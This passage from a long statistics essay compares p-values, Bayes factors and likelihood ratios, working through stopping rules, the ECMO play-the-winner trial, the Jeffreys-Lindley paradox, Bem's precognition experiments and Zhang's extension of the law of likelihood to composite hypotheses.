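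To see how the proof works, suppose the physicians toss a coin. If it lands heads, they observe eight changers, and if it lands tails, they continue until a child improves. Two possible results are heads, after which one of the eight changers improves, and tails, after which the first improvement comes at the eighth change. By conditionality, each result carries the same evidence as it would have without the coin.

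Suppose someone knows only that one of these two results occurred. Their probabilities are ½ × 8θ⁷(1 − θ) and ½ × θ⁷(1 − θ), so the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin landed heads, whatever θ is. Learning which way the coin landed therefore gives no information about θ, and by sufficiency the two results provide the same evidence. So seven of eight provides the same evidence under both plans.

Deborah Mayo objects that no one who measures evidence by error probabilities can take both steps of the proof. Conditionality requires a p-value of 0.035 after heads and 0.008 after tails, but merging the two results requires a single p-value averaged over the toss, 0.021. Some statisticians, including Philip Dawid, think the proof survives her criticism, and the philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new one in 2014. Birnbaum himself had abandoned both conditionality and the likelihood principle by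 1969. He wanted a concept of evidence under which strong evidence against a true hypothesis would be rare, and the likelihood principle does not guarantee that.

### The engineer's voltmeter

The statistician John Pratt told a story that makes the dependence on unrealised outcomes look absurd. An engineer measures the voltages of a random sample of electron tubes and gets readings from 75 to 99. A statistician calculates a confidence interval for the average, then notices that the meter only goes up to 100. Any tube above 100 would have given a false reading, so the statistician wants to redo the analysis, even though every tube in the sample was below 100.

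The engineer explains that he had a second meter that reads up to 1,000 volts and would have used it if necessary. The statistician is relieved, but then learns that the second meter was broken on the day of the measurements. Because the engineer would not have waited for it to be repaired, the statistician asks for new measurements, a request the engineer finds absurd.

The state of the other meter does not change the probability density of any tube's reading, so the likelihood is the same throughout. This is a strong argument against letting every unused possibility affect the evidence, but a weaker one against letting stopping rules affect it. The readings ran from 75 to 99 volts, so few tubes were likely to exceed 100. The broken meter therefore hardly changes how often the statistician's method would mislead, whereas a stopping rule can change this a great deal.

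### Sampling until the result is significant

Recall the laboratory whose 100 measurements averaged 0.2, giving p = 0.046. Suppose the technician had checked the result after every measurement, intending to stop once the average was at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and that this first happened at the hundredth. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, gives the probability that this procedure rejects a true null at or before a given number of measurements:

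| Measurements | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a "significant" result | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.375 | 0.53 | 1 |

If stopping earlier counts as stronger evidence against the null, the p-value is 0.375 instead of 0.046. The likelihood ratio for a mean of 0.2 against zero is 7.4 under either stopping plan.

The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage knew in 1963 that this procedure is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. They still held that the data mean the same as if the researcher had planned that sample size from the start. At a 1959 meeting, Savage had argued that if significance levels need adjusting for the stopping rule, that is a flaw in significance levels. Peter Armitage, an expert on trials that researchers monitor as they go, replied of such a stopping rule, "Thou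 shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He added that Bayesians face the same problem, because with a flat prior on the mean the procedure always ends with zero in the tail of the posterior distribution.

Savage replied with the case of two simple hypotheses. If the null is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches r in favour of a fixed alternative is at most 1/r, however long the sampling continues. A ratio of 7.4 therefore turns up in at most 13.5% of runs. (Sequential e-values extend this guarantee to other bets. Chugg and colleagues define them so that it holds under any stopping rule that uses only the data already seen.)

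Mayo objects that Savage had changed the example, because Armitage's alternative was any mean other than zero. Every run eventually reaches 1.96 standard errors from zero, and if analysts may then choose the best-fitting mean as the alternative, the likelihood ratio against the null is at least 6.8. So Savage's bound protects only those likelihoodists who name the alternative in advance.

A common argument for ignoring the stopping rule is that it exists only in the researcher's head. Savage heard this argument from George Barnard in 1952 and at first thought it scandalous. By the 1959 meeting Savage was convinced that stopping rules are irrelevant, but Barnard no longer believed this for tests like Armitage's. Mayo answers that researchers' intentions determine every feature of a test, including a fixed sample size, without making those features private.

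Her own view is that data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. A false claim of an effect is sure to pass if sampling continues until the result is significant, so passing is little evidence for the claim. She doesn't object to all repeated trying. Someone who tries keys until a lock opens has found the right one, because there is no chance of error when the search stops.

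Likelihoodists and most Bayesians take evidence to be a relation between the observed data and the hypotheses, so they consider the researcher's plan irrelevant. Error statisticians think evidence also depends on how the data were produced. Both sides accept the table of probabilities, so it cannot settle the disagreement. It does show that a reader who ignores the stopping rule and treats every reported p-value of 0.046 alike will often be fooled by researchers who sample until they get one.

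### Five p-values for twelve infants

A trial on newborn infants shows how much the p-values can differ in practice. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, studied infants whose lungs were failing so badly that the team expected at least 80% to die with conventional treatment. The alternative was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The team did not want to give half the infants a treatment they believed to be worse, so they used a "play-the-winner" design.

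The design works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The team draws a ball at random to decide the next infant's treatment, then puts it back. They add a ball for the same treatment if the infant lives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies.

The first infant received ECMO and lived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and the next ten infants all received ECMO and lived. In total, 11 of 11 infants survived with ECMO and 0 of 1 with conventional treatment.

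Begg (1990), in *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials*, compares five p-values for this result:

| Outcomes that count as possible | p |
|---|---|
| All allocations, as if each infant had an equal chance of either treatment | 0.001 |
| All allocations, with the urn's probabilities | 0.051 |
| One conventional patient and one death, all pairings equally probable (Fisher's exact test) | 0.083 |
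| One conventional patient and one death, with the urn's probabilities | 0.28 |
| One conventional patient, and the death at its actual place in the sequence, with the urn's probabilities | 0.62 |

The 0.051 comes from the statistician L. J. Wei. Under the null, treatment makes no difference, so the second infant would have died and the others would have lived on either treatment. Only the draws from the urn can vary. Two sequences of draws give ECMO to all 11 survivors. One is the actual sequence, with probability

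1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 1/26

and the other gives ECMO to all 12 infants, with probability 1/78. Together they make 0.051.

To get 0.62, the analyst keeps only the sequences in which exactly one infant received conventional treatment. These have a total probability of 0.062, and the actual sequence accounts for 0.038 of it, or 62%. The share is so high because the team added an ECMO ball to the urn when the second infant died on conventional treatment, which made a long run of ECMO more likely. If that infant had died on ECMO, they would have added a conventional ball. So if only one infant received conventional treatment, it was likely to be the one who died.

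The smallest possible p-value in this last reference set is 0.62, because all that can vary is which infant received conventional treatment, and the actual result is already the least favourable to the null. Fisher's test has the same problem, with a minimum of 1/12. Holding so much of the result fixed leaves the test unable to detect an effect. Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990), in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, found that exact methods that don't hold the totals fixed perform much better in small and moderate trials of this type, and that the analysis should not ignore the design. Both findings support the p-value of 0.051. Begg also argues that this design and such small samples are inappropriate for important medical questions.

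### A choice or a fact?

An analyst cannot choose freely among the four plans for the transplant data. If the physicians planned to observe eight changers, 0.008 is wrong. The stopping rule differs in this from the test statistic, for which several choices can be equally legitimate.

But there may have been no plan of the required type, or the facts may be unclear. In the real transplant study, the number of changers depended on how many of the 21 children happened to change. Published accounts of the ECMO trial conflict. Bartlett and colleagues write that their rule was to stop randomising once they had added ten balls of one type, and then to give every infant the better treatment. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a total of ten patients fixed in advance. Both rules end randomisation after ten infants given the actual results, but with more mixed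 results the ten-ball rule could have continued it to 19.

Under both rules, the last two infants received ECMO automatically, although Bartlett and colleagues count them as randomised in their abstract. If Ware's account is right, Wei's calculation should cover only the first ten infants, which changes the result from 0.051 to 0.064.

This factual uncertainty matters much less than the analyst's decision about what to hold fixed. The p-values 0.051, 0.28 and 0.62 all come from the same urn and 12 infants. A protocol published in advance can establish when the researchers meant to stop, but not whether the p-value should treat the number of conventional patients as fixed. Analysts have to choose that part of the reference set, and they can defend their choice only by argument, for example about power.

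Bayesians can avoid both problems. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, start with uniform priors on the two survival rates and get a probability of 90/91, or 0.989, that ECMO has the higher rate. This probability is the same whether the team planned to stop after 12 infants, planned to stop after one death on conventional treatment, or had no plan. However, Pawel and Held (2026), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, show that it falls to 0.86 if the analyst gives the hypothesis of no difference a prior probability of one half. Later trials confirmed that ECMO works, but the prior strongly affects the answer here because only one infant received conventional treatment.

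## Choosing the prior for a Bayes factor

A Bayes factor doesn't depend on results that could have occurred but didn't, so it needs no reference set. But it does need the probability of the observed result under each hypothesis. The analyst can't calculate that probability for a composite hypothesis, such as "θ is above 1/2", without first deciding how much weight to give each value of θ.

An alternative with only two values is enough to show the effect. Against θ = 1/2, the likelihood ratio is 2.9 for θ = 0.6 and 12.2 for θ = 0.9. If each value gets half the weight, the Bayes factor is the average, 7.6. If 0.6 gets 90% of the weight, the Bayes factor is 3.8. Whenever the null is simple, a Bayes factor is an average of likelihood ratios in this way, so no prior can raise it above the highest of them, which for these data is 12.6, at θ = 7/8. (It is also an e-value, by the same argument that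 Chugg and colleagues give for likelihood ratios.)

These weights are separate from the prior odds, which express how plausible the alternative as a whole is compared with the null. The physician who began at even odds and the colleague who began at 20 to 1 for the null will compute the same Bayes factor if they use the same weights. Two people with the same prior odds can compute different Bayes factors if their weights differ. Reporting a Bayes factor instead of a posterior probability removes the prior odds from the result, but the result still depends on the prior within the hypothesis.

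### Four priors for the transplant data

Under the null, seven of eight has probability 0.031. Here are four reasonable priors for the alternative:

| Prior on θ | Probability of seven of eight | Bayes factor against θ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.111 | 3.6 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.105 | 3.4 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Uniform from 1/2 to 1 | 0.218 | 7.0 |

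A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes all nine possible results equally probable, so a result of seven has probability 1/9. Jeffreys designed his prior, which puts extra weight near 0 and 1, so that an analyst who worked with the odds instead of θ, for example, would get the same answer. Beta(10, 10) is a bell-shaped curve with about 95% of its weight between 0.29 and 0.71, which suits someone who thinks that any imbalance will be modest. The last prior suits someone who thinks that change can only go toward over-reactivity.

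All four Bayes factors favour the alternative, but the choice of prior changes which label they get on Jeffreys's verbal scale. The scale labels values from 1 to 3 "worth no more than a bare mention" and values from 3 to 10 "substantial".

The null can need a prior too. If the physicians compare "θ above 1/2" with "θ below 1/2" and use a uniform prior within each, the Bayes factor is 50. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), which covers case-study evidence in the social sciences, recommends also giving the rival hypothesis the weights that help it most. Here, putting all the weight for "θ below 1/2" at the boundary lowers the Bayes factor from 50 to 7.0.

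### A verdict that reverses

In the laboratory example, the choice of prior also changes which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours. The 100 measurements have a known standard deviation of 1 and average 0.2, which is two standard errors from the null value of zero (z = 2). Suppose the alternative gives the true mean μ a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ.

Under the null, the average of n measurements has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Under the alternative, the average is the sum of μ, which has variance τ², and the measurement error, which has variance 1/n. It is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance τ² + 1/n. Dividing one density by the other at the observed average gives

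BF = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

With n = 100 and z = 2:

| τ | First factor | Second factor | Bayes factor for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.07 |

The same measurements give weak evidence for the alternative when τ = 0.2 and evidence of about 14 to 1 for the null when τ = 10.

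The second factor measures how much better the alternative fits, and it can never exceed exp(z²/2) = 7.4, the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting mean. The first factor can get arbitrarily close to zero. Once τ is much larger than the standard error, it is roughly the standard error divided by τ, so making the prior ten times wider divides the Bayes factor by about ten. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) calls this ratio the Occam factor and interprets it as the probability that a value drawn at random from the prior would be consistent with the data. The prior puts 48% of its weight on means between 0 and 0.4 when τ = 0.2, but 1.6% when τ = 10, because most of its weight is then on means several units from zero, which the data rule out.

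The effect of the prior's width on the Bayes factor surprises people who are used to estimation, where a wide prior is the cautious choice. Changing τ from 1 to 10 moves the estimate of the mean only from 0.198 to 0.200, but it changes the Bayes factor by a factor of ten.

As τ grows without limit, the Bayes factor goes to zero whatever the data. Even an average five standard errors from zero would favour the null if τ were above about 27,000. A completely flat prior over all means doesn't work either, because its total weight is infinite. Multiplying the prior by any constant leaves it flat but multiplies the Bayes factor by the same constant. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats this difficulty with infinite priors as a problem within Bayesian testing, separate from the better-known conflict with p-values.

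### More data and the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

In the formula, n and τ appear only in the product nτ², so if z stays the same, a hundred times as many measurements has the same effect on the Bayes factor as a prior ten times as wide. With τ = 1 and z = 2, the Bayes factor is 0.72 for 100 measurements, 0.07 for 10,000 and 0.007 for a million, while the p-value is 0.046 every time. With the same τ and about 16,800 measurements, someone who started from even odds and got a result just significant at the 5% level should give the null a 95% probability of being true.

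Harold Jeffreys found what is now called the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox when he began to derive Bayes factors in 1935, and he thought the result was correct. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) traces it through 16 articles and two books that he had published by 1957. That year Dennis Lindley made it famous as "a statistical paradox", and Maurice Bartlett pointed out that Lindley's version had neglected the role of the prior's width. Jeffreys reasoned that an average of 0.002 from a million measurements, although two standard errors from zero, is very close to zero compared with the effects that the alternative hypothesis allows. He argued that no sensible measure of evidence could depend on the number of standard errors alone.

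The conflict does not require an exact null. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that spreading the null over a narrow interval makes no material difference. Wagenmakers and Ly say the conflict arises whenever a sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than a proponent's. It is milder in that case, however. If the sceptic uses τ = 0.1 and the proponent τ = 1, and z stays at 2 while n grows, the Bayes factor for the proponent levels off at 0.1 rather than falling to zero as it would with an exact null.

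If there is a real effect, z will tend to grow beyond 2 as data accumulate. If the next 900 measurements also averaged 0.2, z would be 6.3, and the Bayes factor for the alternative would be about 15 million with τ = 1 and 1.5 million with τ = 10. So enough data will overcome any fixed prior of this type and point to the true hypothesis. The two analysts' Bayes factors will still differ by a factor of ten however much data they collect, but the difference will stop mattering because both numbers will be enormous.

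Some Bayesians would like to remove n from the formula. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) shows that a prior chosen to be indifferent to the sample size removes both n and the paradox. Within the normal family, this requires τ to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A laboratory that planned more measurements would then have to expect smaller effects, which is hard to justify unless it chose the sample size with the expected effect in mind.

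Another response is to question the probability that the analyst gives to μ = 0 exactly. Stephen Senn's *Double Jeopardy?* contrasts this lump of probability with the smooth priors that Laplace used. For the laboratory data, a smooth, nearly flat prior gives a posterior probability of 0.023 that μ is zero or less, the same as the one-sided p-value. A prior with half its probability on zero and half on a normal distribution with τ = 1 gives a posterior probability of 0.58 that μ is zero.

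Jeffreys gave general laws a substantial lump of prior probability so that evidence could make them probable. Under Laplace's approach, a naturalist who has seen one in a thousand of England's feathered animals, all with beaks, should give a probability of only about one in a thousand to the claim that all of them have beaks. Senn thinks that neither Laplace's nor Jeffreys's type of prior suits most practical problems. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun replied that he wants to test the exact null, since a "drug" might be a homeopathic pill with nothing in it. I think Senn and Colquhoun disagree about which question to ask, and that has to be settled before anyone can choose the prior's width.

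### Nine experiments on precognition

A well-known dispute over a Bayes factor prior began in 2011, when the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. In one, 100 participants guessed which side of a screen a picture would appear on before the computer had chosen the side. For erotic pictures, they were right 53.1% of the time (t = 2.51). Eight of the nine experiments were significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests, and the combined two-sided p-value was about 3 in 100 billion.

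Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, objected that Bem had explored the data before testing them, and that p-values overstate the evidence. They suggested 10⁻²⁰ as an illustrative prior probability for precognition, partly because a gambler who could call the colour in roulette 53.1% of the time would have a 48.6% chance of turning 100 euros into a million. Their Bayes factors depended on the prior for the effect size, not on this probability. The effect size is the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation between participants. For its prior they used a standard Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed curve with half its probability beyond ±1.

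With this prior, only one of ten tests gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and the rest gave little evidence either way. Wagenmakers and colleagues added that the conclusion held for a wide range of other priors.

Bem and two statisticians, Utts and Johnson, replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that the Cauchy prior puts 57% of its weight on effect sizes of 0.8 or more in either direction, and 6% beyond 10, whereas effects in psychology are typically 0.2 to 0.3. In the experiment with erotic pictures, the standard deviation between participants was about 12 percentage points, so if precognition exists, this prior gives an even chance that the true hit rate is above 62% or below 38%. Wagenmakers and colleagues could hardly have considered that plausible, given their own roulette argument.

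Bem and colleagues proposed a normal prior with 90% of its weight on effect sizes between −0.5 and 0.5. These are some of the results, as Bayes factors for precognition:

| | Standard Cauchy prior | Bem and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (the picture guesses) | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| Experiment 7 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Experiment 9 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine multiplied together | 0.63 | 13,669 |

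In most of the experiments, the two priors give Bayes factors that differ by a factor of about three. Multiplying the nine Bayes factors under each prior gives products that differ by a factor of more than 21,000. Bem and colleagues also tried a Cauchy prior with 90% of its weight between −0.5 and 0.5, which gave a combined Bayes factor of 1,964. They complained that the robustness check by Wagenmakers and colleagues had covered only wide priors. Wagenmakers's group stood by its analysis in a rebuttal that it never submitted to a journal, as he recounts in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* on Bayesian Spectacles.

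The psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey criticised Wagenmakers and colleagues for assessing each experiment in isolation. Rouder and Morey also showed that multiplying the separate Bayes factors does not give the total evidence when the experiments share one effect size, because each factor uses the original prior instead of one updated with the earlier results. For example, if the 100 laboratory measurements are split into four batches of 25, each averaging 0.2, then with τ = 1 each batch has a Bayes factor of 0.32, and the product is 0.01. The Bayes factor for all 100 together is 0.72. The product would be right only if each batch had its own true mean, unrelated to the others, and Bem and colleagues did assume that effect sizes were independent across experiments.

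Rouder and Morey assumed one effect size for all the experiments they combined and gave it a Cauchy prior restricted to the predicted direction. They left out three experiments in which they thought the predicted direction was unclear, and they analysed each type of picture or word separately. Their Bayes factors for precognition were 1.6 for erotic material, 3.2 for neutral material and about 40 for other emotional material. They remarked that someone who began with odds of a million to one against precognition should still hold odds of 25,000 to one against it after a Bayes factor of 40.

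Published combined Bayes factors for Bem's experiments include 0.63, about 40 and 13,669, although some of the difference comes from how analysts combined the experiments and which ones they included. On the choice of prior, I think Bem and colleagues had the better case, because their prior, unlike the standard Cauchy, describes effects that a believer in precognition might expect.

That still didn't mean precognition was real. In *Correcting the Past*, Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) repeated the procedure of two of the experiments with 3,289 participants and found no effect. The average effect size across all replication attempts was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

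In *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prior matters in Bem's data. They properly combined the nine experiments and varied the standard deviation of a normal prior on the average effect from 0 to 2. The Bayes factor for precognition was above 100 at almost every standard deviation. When they added models of publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published and others not to be, it fell to around 1 or below at every standard deviation. Varying the prior alone would have made the evidence look both extreme and robust. The assumption that mattered most was the absence of publication bias, which both sides had shared in 2011.

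Checks of this kind used to be slow because the analyst had to refit the model for every prior. The method of Bartoš and colleagues needs one extra fit, which treats the width of the prior as unknown, and the Bayes factor at every width can be derived from that fit. For the first analysis of Bem's data, this took less than a minute, compared with 13 minutes for refitting at ten widths.

The prior's width does not always affect which hypothesis the evidence favours. In one replication, 53 people smiled and 57 pouted while rating cartoons, and the smilers found them slightly less funny, contrary to the theory. The evidence favours the null at every prior width. The normal formula explains this, because if z is 1 or less, any gain in fit is smaller than the loss from spreading the prior, so the Bayes factor is below 1 for every τ. Width can change which hypothesis is favoured only when z is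 above 1.

### Standard priors

If analysts can't agree on a prior, they could agree on a convention. Several conventions exist, and they don't give the same answer.

Wagenmakers and colleagues used the Jeffreys–Zellner–Siow prior, which combines a Cauchy prior on the effect size with Jeffreys's standard prior on the unknown variance. With a normal prior and an unknown variance, the Bayes factor for a given sample size would stay below a fixed ceiling however extreme the data were. The Cauchy prior's heavy tails remove that ceiling. Because the Cauchy prior is on the effect size, the result also doesn't change if the laboratory switches from grams to ounces. But the Cauchy prior needs a scale, and the convention has changed from 1, which Wagenmakers and colleagues used, to 0.707, the default that Bartoš and colleagues start from.

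James Berger and Luis Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor uses some of the data to create the prior. The analyst starts with a flat prior, updates it on the smallest sample that turns it into a proper probability distribution, and calculates the Bayes factor from the rest of the data. In the laboratory example, one measurement is enough. Since the choice of measurement is arbitrary, the analyst repeats the calculation with each of the 100 and takes the arithmetic or geometric mean of the results.

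Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids picking out individual measurements. It uses a fraction b of the information in the whole sample to turn the flat prior into a proper one, by raising the likelihood to the power b. In the laboratory example the result is

BF = √b × exp[(1 − b) × z²/2]

The obvious fraction is the smallest that will work, here b = 1/100. O'Hagan also suggested larger fractions, such as 1/√n (1/10 here), for analysts worried about robustness.

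| Convention | Bayes factor for the alternative, 100 measurements |
|---|---|
| Normal prior with τ = 1 | 0.72 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 1 | 0.56 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 0.707 | 0.76 |
| Intrinsic, arithmetic average | about 0.52 |
| Intrinsic, geometric average | 0.44 |
| Fractional, b = 1/100 | 0.72 |
| Fractional, b = 1/10 | 1.9 |

(The arithmetic average depends on the individual measurements, and 0.52 is typical for a normal sample.)

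Six of the seven Bayes factors are fairly close because most of them are equivalent to using a prior with about as much information as one or two measurements. The one that reverses the conclusion uses a prior with as much information as ten measurements.

Intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors also depart from the definition of a Bayes factor, because the analyst does not fix the prior before seeing the data. For large samples, the arithmetic intrinsic Bayes factor is close to an ordinary Bayes factor with a particular prior, which in this example is normal with variance 2, so an analyst who likes that answer can use that prior from the start.

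A convention can also depend on how the researchers designed the study. The Jeffreys prior is based on how much information the planned experiment is expected to give about θ, so it changes with the plan. For eight changers it is Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the Bayes factor for the transplant data is 3.4. If the physicians had planned to stop at the first child to improve, the prior would be proportional to θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1). This has infinite total weight near θ = 1, so it gives no Bayes factor. A Bayesian who uses this rule therefore loses an advantage that Bayesian analysis had in the ECMO trial, where the answer did not depend on when the team planned to stop.

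Effect sizes raise a similar difficulty. If Bem's participants had each made four times as many guesses, luck would have averaged out more and the standard deviation of their hit rates would have been about half as large. The same Cauchy prior on the effect size would then correspond to hit rates about half as far from 50%, even though nothing about precognition would have changed.

*Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, prompted by the Bem dispute, criticizes users of default priors for leaving out what they know about the subject. Borrowing a line from Leonard Savage, it says they want to make "the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian egg". It also criticizes them for not choosing defaults that give well-calibrated inferences. A default could in principle meet the second criticism, but the first applies to any default.

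### Is the prior part of the hypothesis?

If Morey and colleagues are right that analysts with different priors are testing different hypotheses, much of the disagreement between their Bayes factors is harmless. Bartoš and colleagues take the same view, calling the prior "an integral part of the model".

Some priors clearly express different hypotheses. "θ is somewhere between 1/2 and 1" and "θ is somewhere between 0 and 1" are different claims, so it is not odd that their Bayes factors are 7.0 and 3.6, respectively. The narrower claim has the higher Bayes factor even though it implies the broader one, and Michael Lavine and Mark Schervish based a formal objection to Bayes factors on such cases. In the Bem dispute, people also claim that precognition is about as strong as other psychological effects, and that claim deserves its own test.

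The argument that a prior is part of the hypothesis is less convincing for default priors. When the standard scale of the Cauchy prior went from 1 to 0.707, psychologists did not revise their theories to match. A hypothesis about children's airways can't depend on when the physicians planned to stop collecting data, as the Jeffreys prior does. And if the analyst builds a prior from part of the data, nobody could have claimed it before seeing the data.

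A more general problem is that data can often settle very little between two such "hypotheses". Suppose one physician's alternative is the uniform prior, another's is Beta(10, 10), and the true θ is 0.8. As the number of children grows, the Bayes factor between the two priors levels off at the ratio of their densities at 0.8, which is about 16 in favour of the uniform prior. If the true θ is 0.6, it levels off at 2.4 in favour of Beta(10, 10). By contrast, enough data would produce an arbitrarily large Bayes factor between "θ = 0.8" and "θ = 0.6". Once both physicians know that θ is 0.8, they can disagree only about what they should have expected beforehand.

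A defender can reply that a Bayes factor should depend on prior expectations, because a hypothesis earns support by predicting the data in advance. That is a coherent notion of evidence, and it does distinguish the two priors. The uniform prior gives the result of seven out of eight a probability of 0.111, while Beta(10, 10) gives it 0.052. But this notion applies only if someone is prepared to make the prediction. If the physicians ask whether change has a preferred direction but have no view on how strong the preference might be, the defence gives them no basis for choosing between Bayes factors of 1.6 and 3.6, because it implies that their question is incomplete without such a view.

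The prior is a factual claim when it describes how θ actually varies, for example from hospital to hospital. Results from enough hospitals can then show, with as much certainty as anyone wants, that the uniform prior is wrong and Beta(10, 10) is right. Bem and colleagues came closest to using such a prior when they based theirs on effect sizes from earlier studies, including a survey of 25,000 studies in social psychology, but this still required deciding that precognition belongs with those studies.

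## Extending the likelihood ratio to composite hypotheses

Likelihoodists avoid choosing a prior by not measuring evidence about hypotheses that would need one. Their basic rule is the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965. If hypothesis A gives the observed data probability p_A and hypothesis B gives them a smaller probability p_B, the data support A over B, and the ratio p_A/p_B measures how strongly.

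The law compares one probability from each hypothesis, so it applies only when both are simple. The analyst then has nothing left to choose. Seven of eight has probability 0.336 if θ is 0.8 and 0.031 if θ is 0.5, a ratio of 10.7. If the physicians had also recorded the order of the eight changes, which has no bearing on θ, this would divide both probabilities by eight and leave the ratio unchanged. The difference between the probabilities, however, would fall from 0.304 to 0.038. Ratios from independent studies also multiply, so a second hospital with the same result would bring the total to about 115.

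Royall suggested calling a likelihood ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 strong. Three heads in a row give a ratio of 8 for a two-headed coin against a fair one, and five heads give 32. These labels make sense only if a given ratio means the same thing in every problem. Hacking doubted that it does, as Mayo recalls in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*.

### Why Edwards and Royall stopped at simple hypotheses

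The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, whose 1972 book *Likelihood* helped found the likelihood school, and Royall, whose book appeared in 1997, both restricted the law of likelihood to simple hypotheses. Chalom and Prado (2015) write in *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* that Edwards dismissed composite hypotheses as "uninteresting to science", while Royall considered the restriction an advantage. Bickel (2014) writes in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm* that they mainly wanted to avoid the subjectivity of priors.

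Edwards warned that the area under part of a likelihood curve has no special meaning. For the transplant data, the area to the right of θ = 1/2 is 50 times the area to the left. If we plot the same likelihoods against the log odds, the ratio is 127. The data and hypotheses are the same in both plots, so an area can measure evidence only if we first choose a scale, which amounts to choosing a prior.

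Royall's reason concerns how evidence should change belief. Most values of θ above 1/2 fit seven of eight better than 1/2 does, but values above 0.996 fit worse, because they make even one improvement very unlikely. At θ = 0.999 the likelihood is only a quarter of what it is at 1/2. So whether the data should raise or lower someone's odds on "θ is above 1/2" depends on how that person spreads their belief over the values above 1/2. The direction is the same for every spread only if every value in one hypothesis fits better than every value in the other.

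The restriction excludes some natural questions, as one of Royall's examples shows. Seventeen patients receive a new treatment and nine of them improve, while the standard treatment works for about 20%. The natural question is whether the new success rate is above 0.2, which compares two composite hypotheses. Royall recommends comparing selected pairs of values instead. The data favor a success rate of 0.3 over 0.2 by a factor of 13, and 0.5 over 0.2 by a factor of 89, but they favor 0.2 over 0.9 by a factor of 22. Zhiwei Zhang, then a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, objected that the choice of pairs is subjective and that even a long list may not answer the question. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, points out that confirmatory clinical trials often ask questions of this form, such as whether a new drug is better than a placebo, or no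 worse than the standard drug by more than a set margin.

Jeffrey Blume, a likelihoodist like Royall, argued in 2002 that a graph of the likelihood function shows all the evidence and needs no further summary. That is reasonable for a reader with time to study the graph, but a regulator who must approve or reject a drug still needs to know whether the data favour one specific claim over another.

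### Letting the best value stand for the hypothesis

The simplest extension gives each hypothesis the likelihood of its best-fitting value:

maximised ratio = (highest L(θ) within H₁) / (highest L(θ) within H₀)

In standard likelihood ratio tests, analysts have long compared this statistic with a critical value that depends on the number of parameters and the chosen error rate. Zhang and David Bickel independently proposed reading its value directly as the strength of evidence. Bickel's first version dates from 2008 and Zhang's from early 2009.

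For the transplant data the best-fitting value is the observed proportion, 7/8. The calculation for a proportion, which Zhang (2023), in *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology*, sets out in general form, is

(0.875/0.5)⁷ × (0.125/0.5)¹ = 12.6

This is the ratio for "θ differs from 1/2" against "θ = 1/2". It is also the ratio for "θ is above 1/2" against "θ is at or below 1/2", because the best-fitting value at or below 1/2 is 1/2. For Royall's 17 patients, the maximised ratio is 91 in favour of a success rate above 0.2.

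Zhang derives the direction of the evidence from two axioms:

1. If every value in hypothesis A has a higher likelihood than every value in hypothesis B, the data support A over B.
2. If the data support A over B, and A implies a broader hypothesis C, then the data support C over B.

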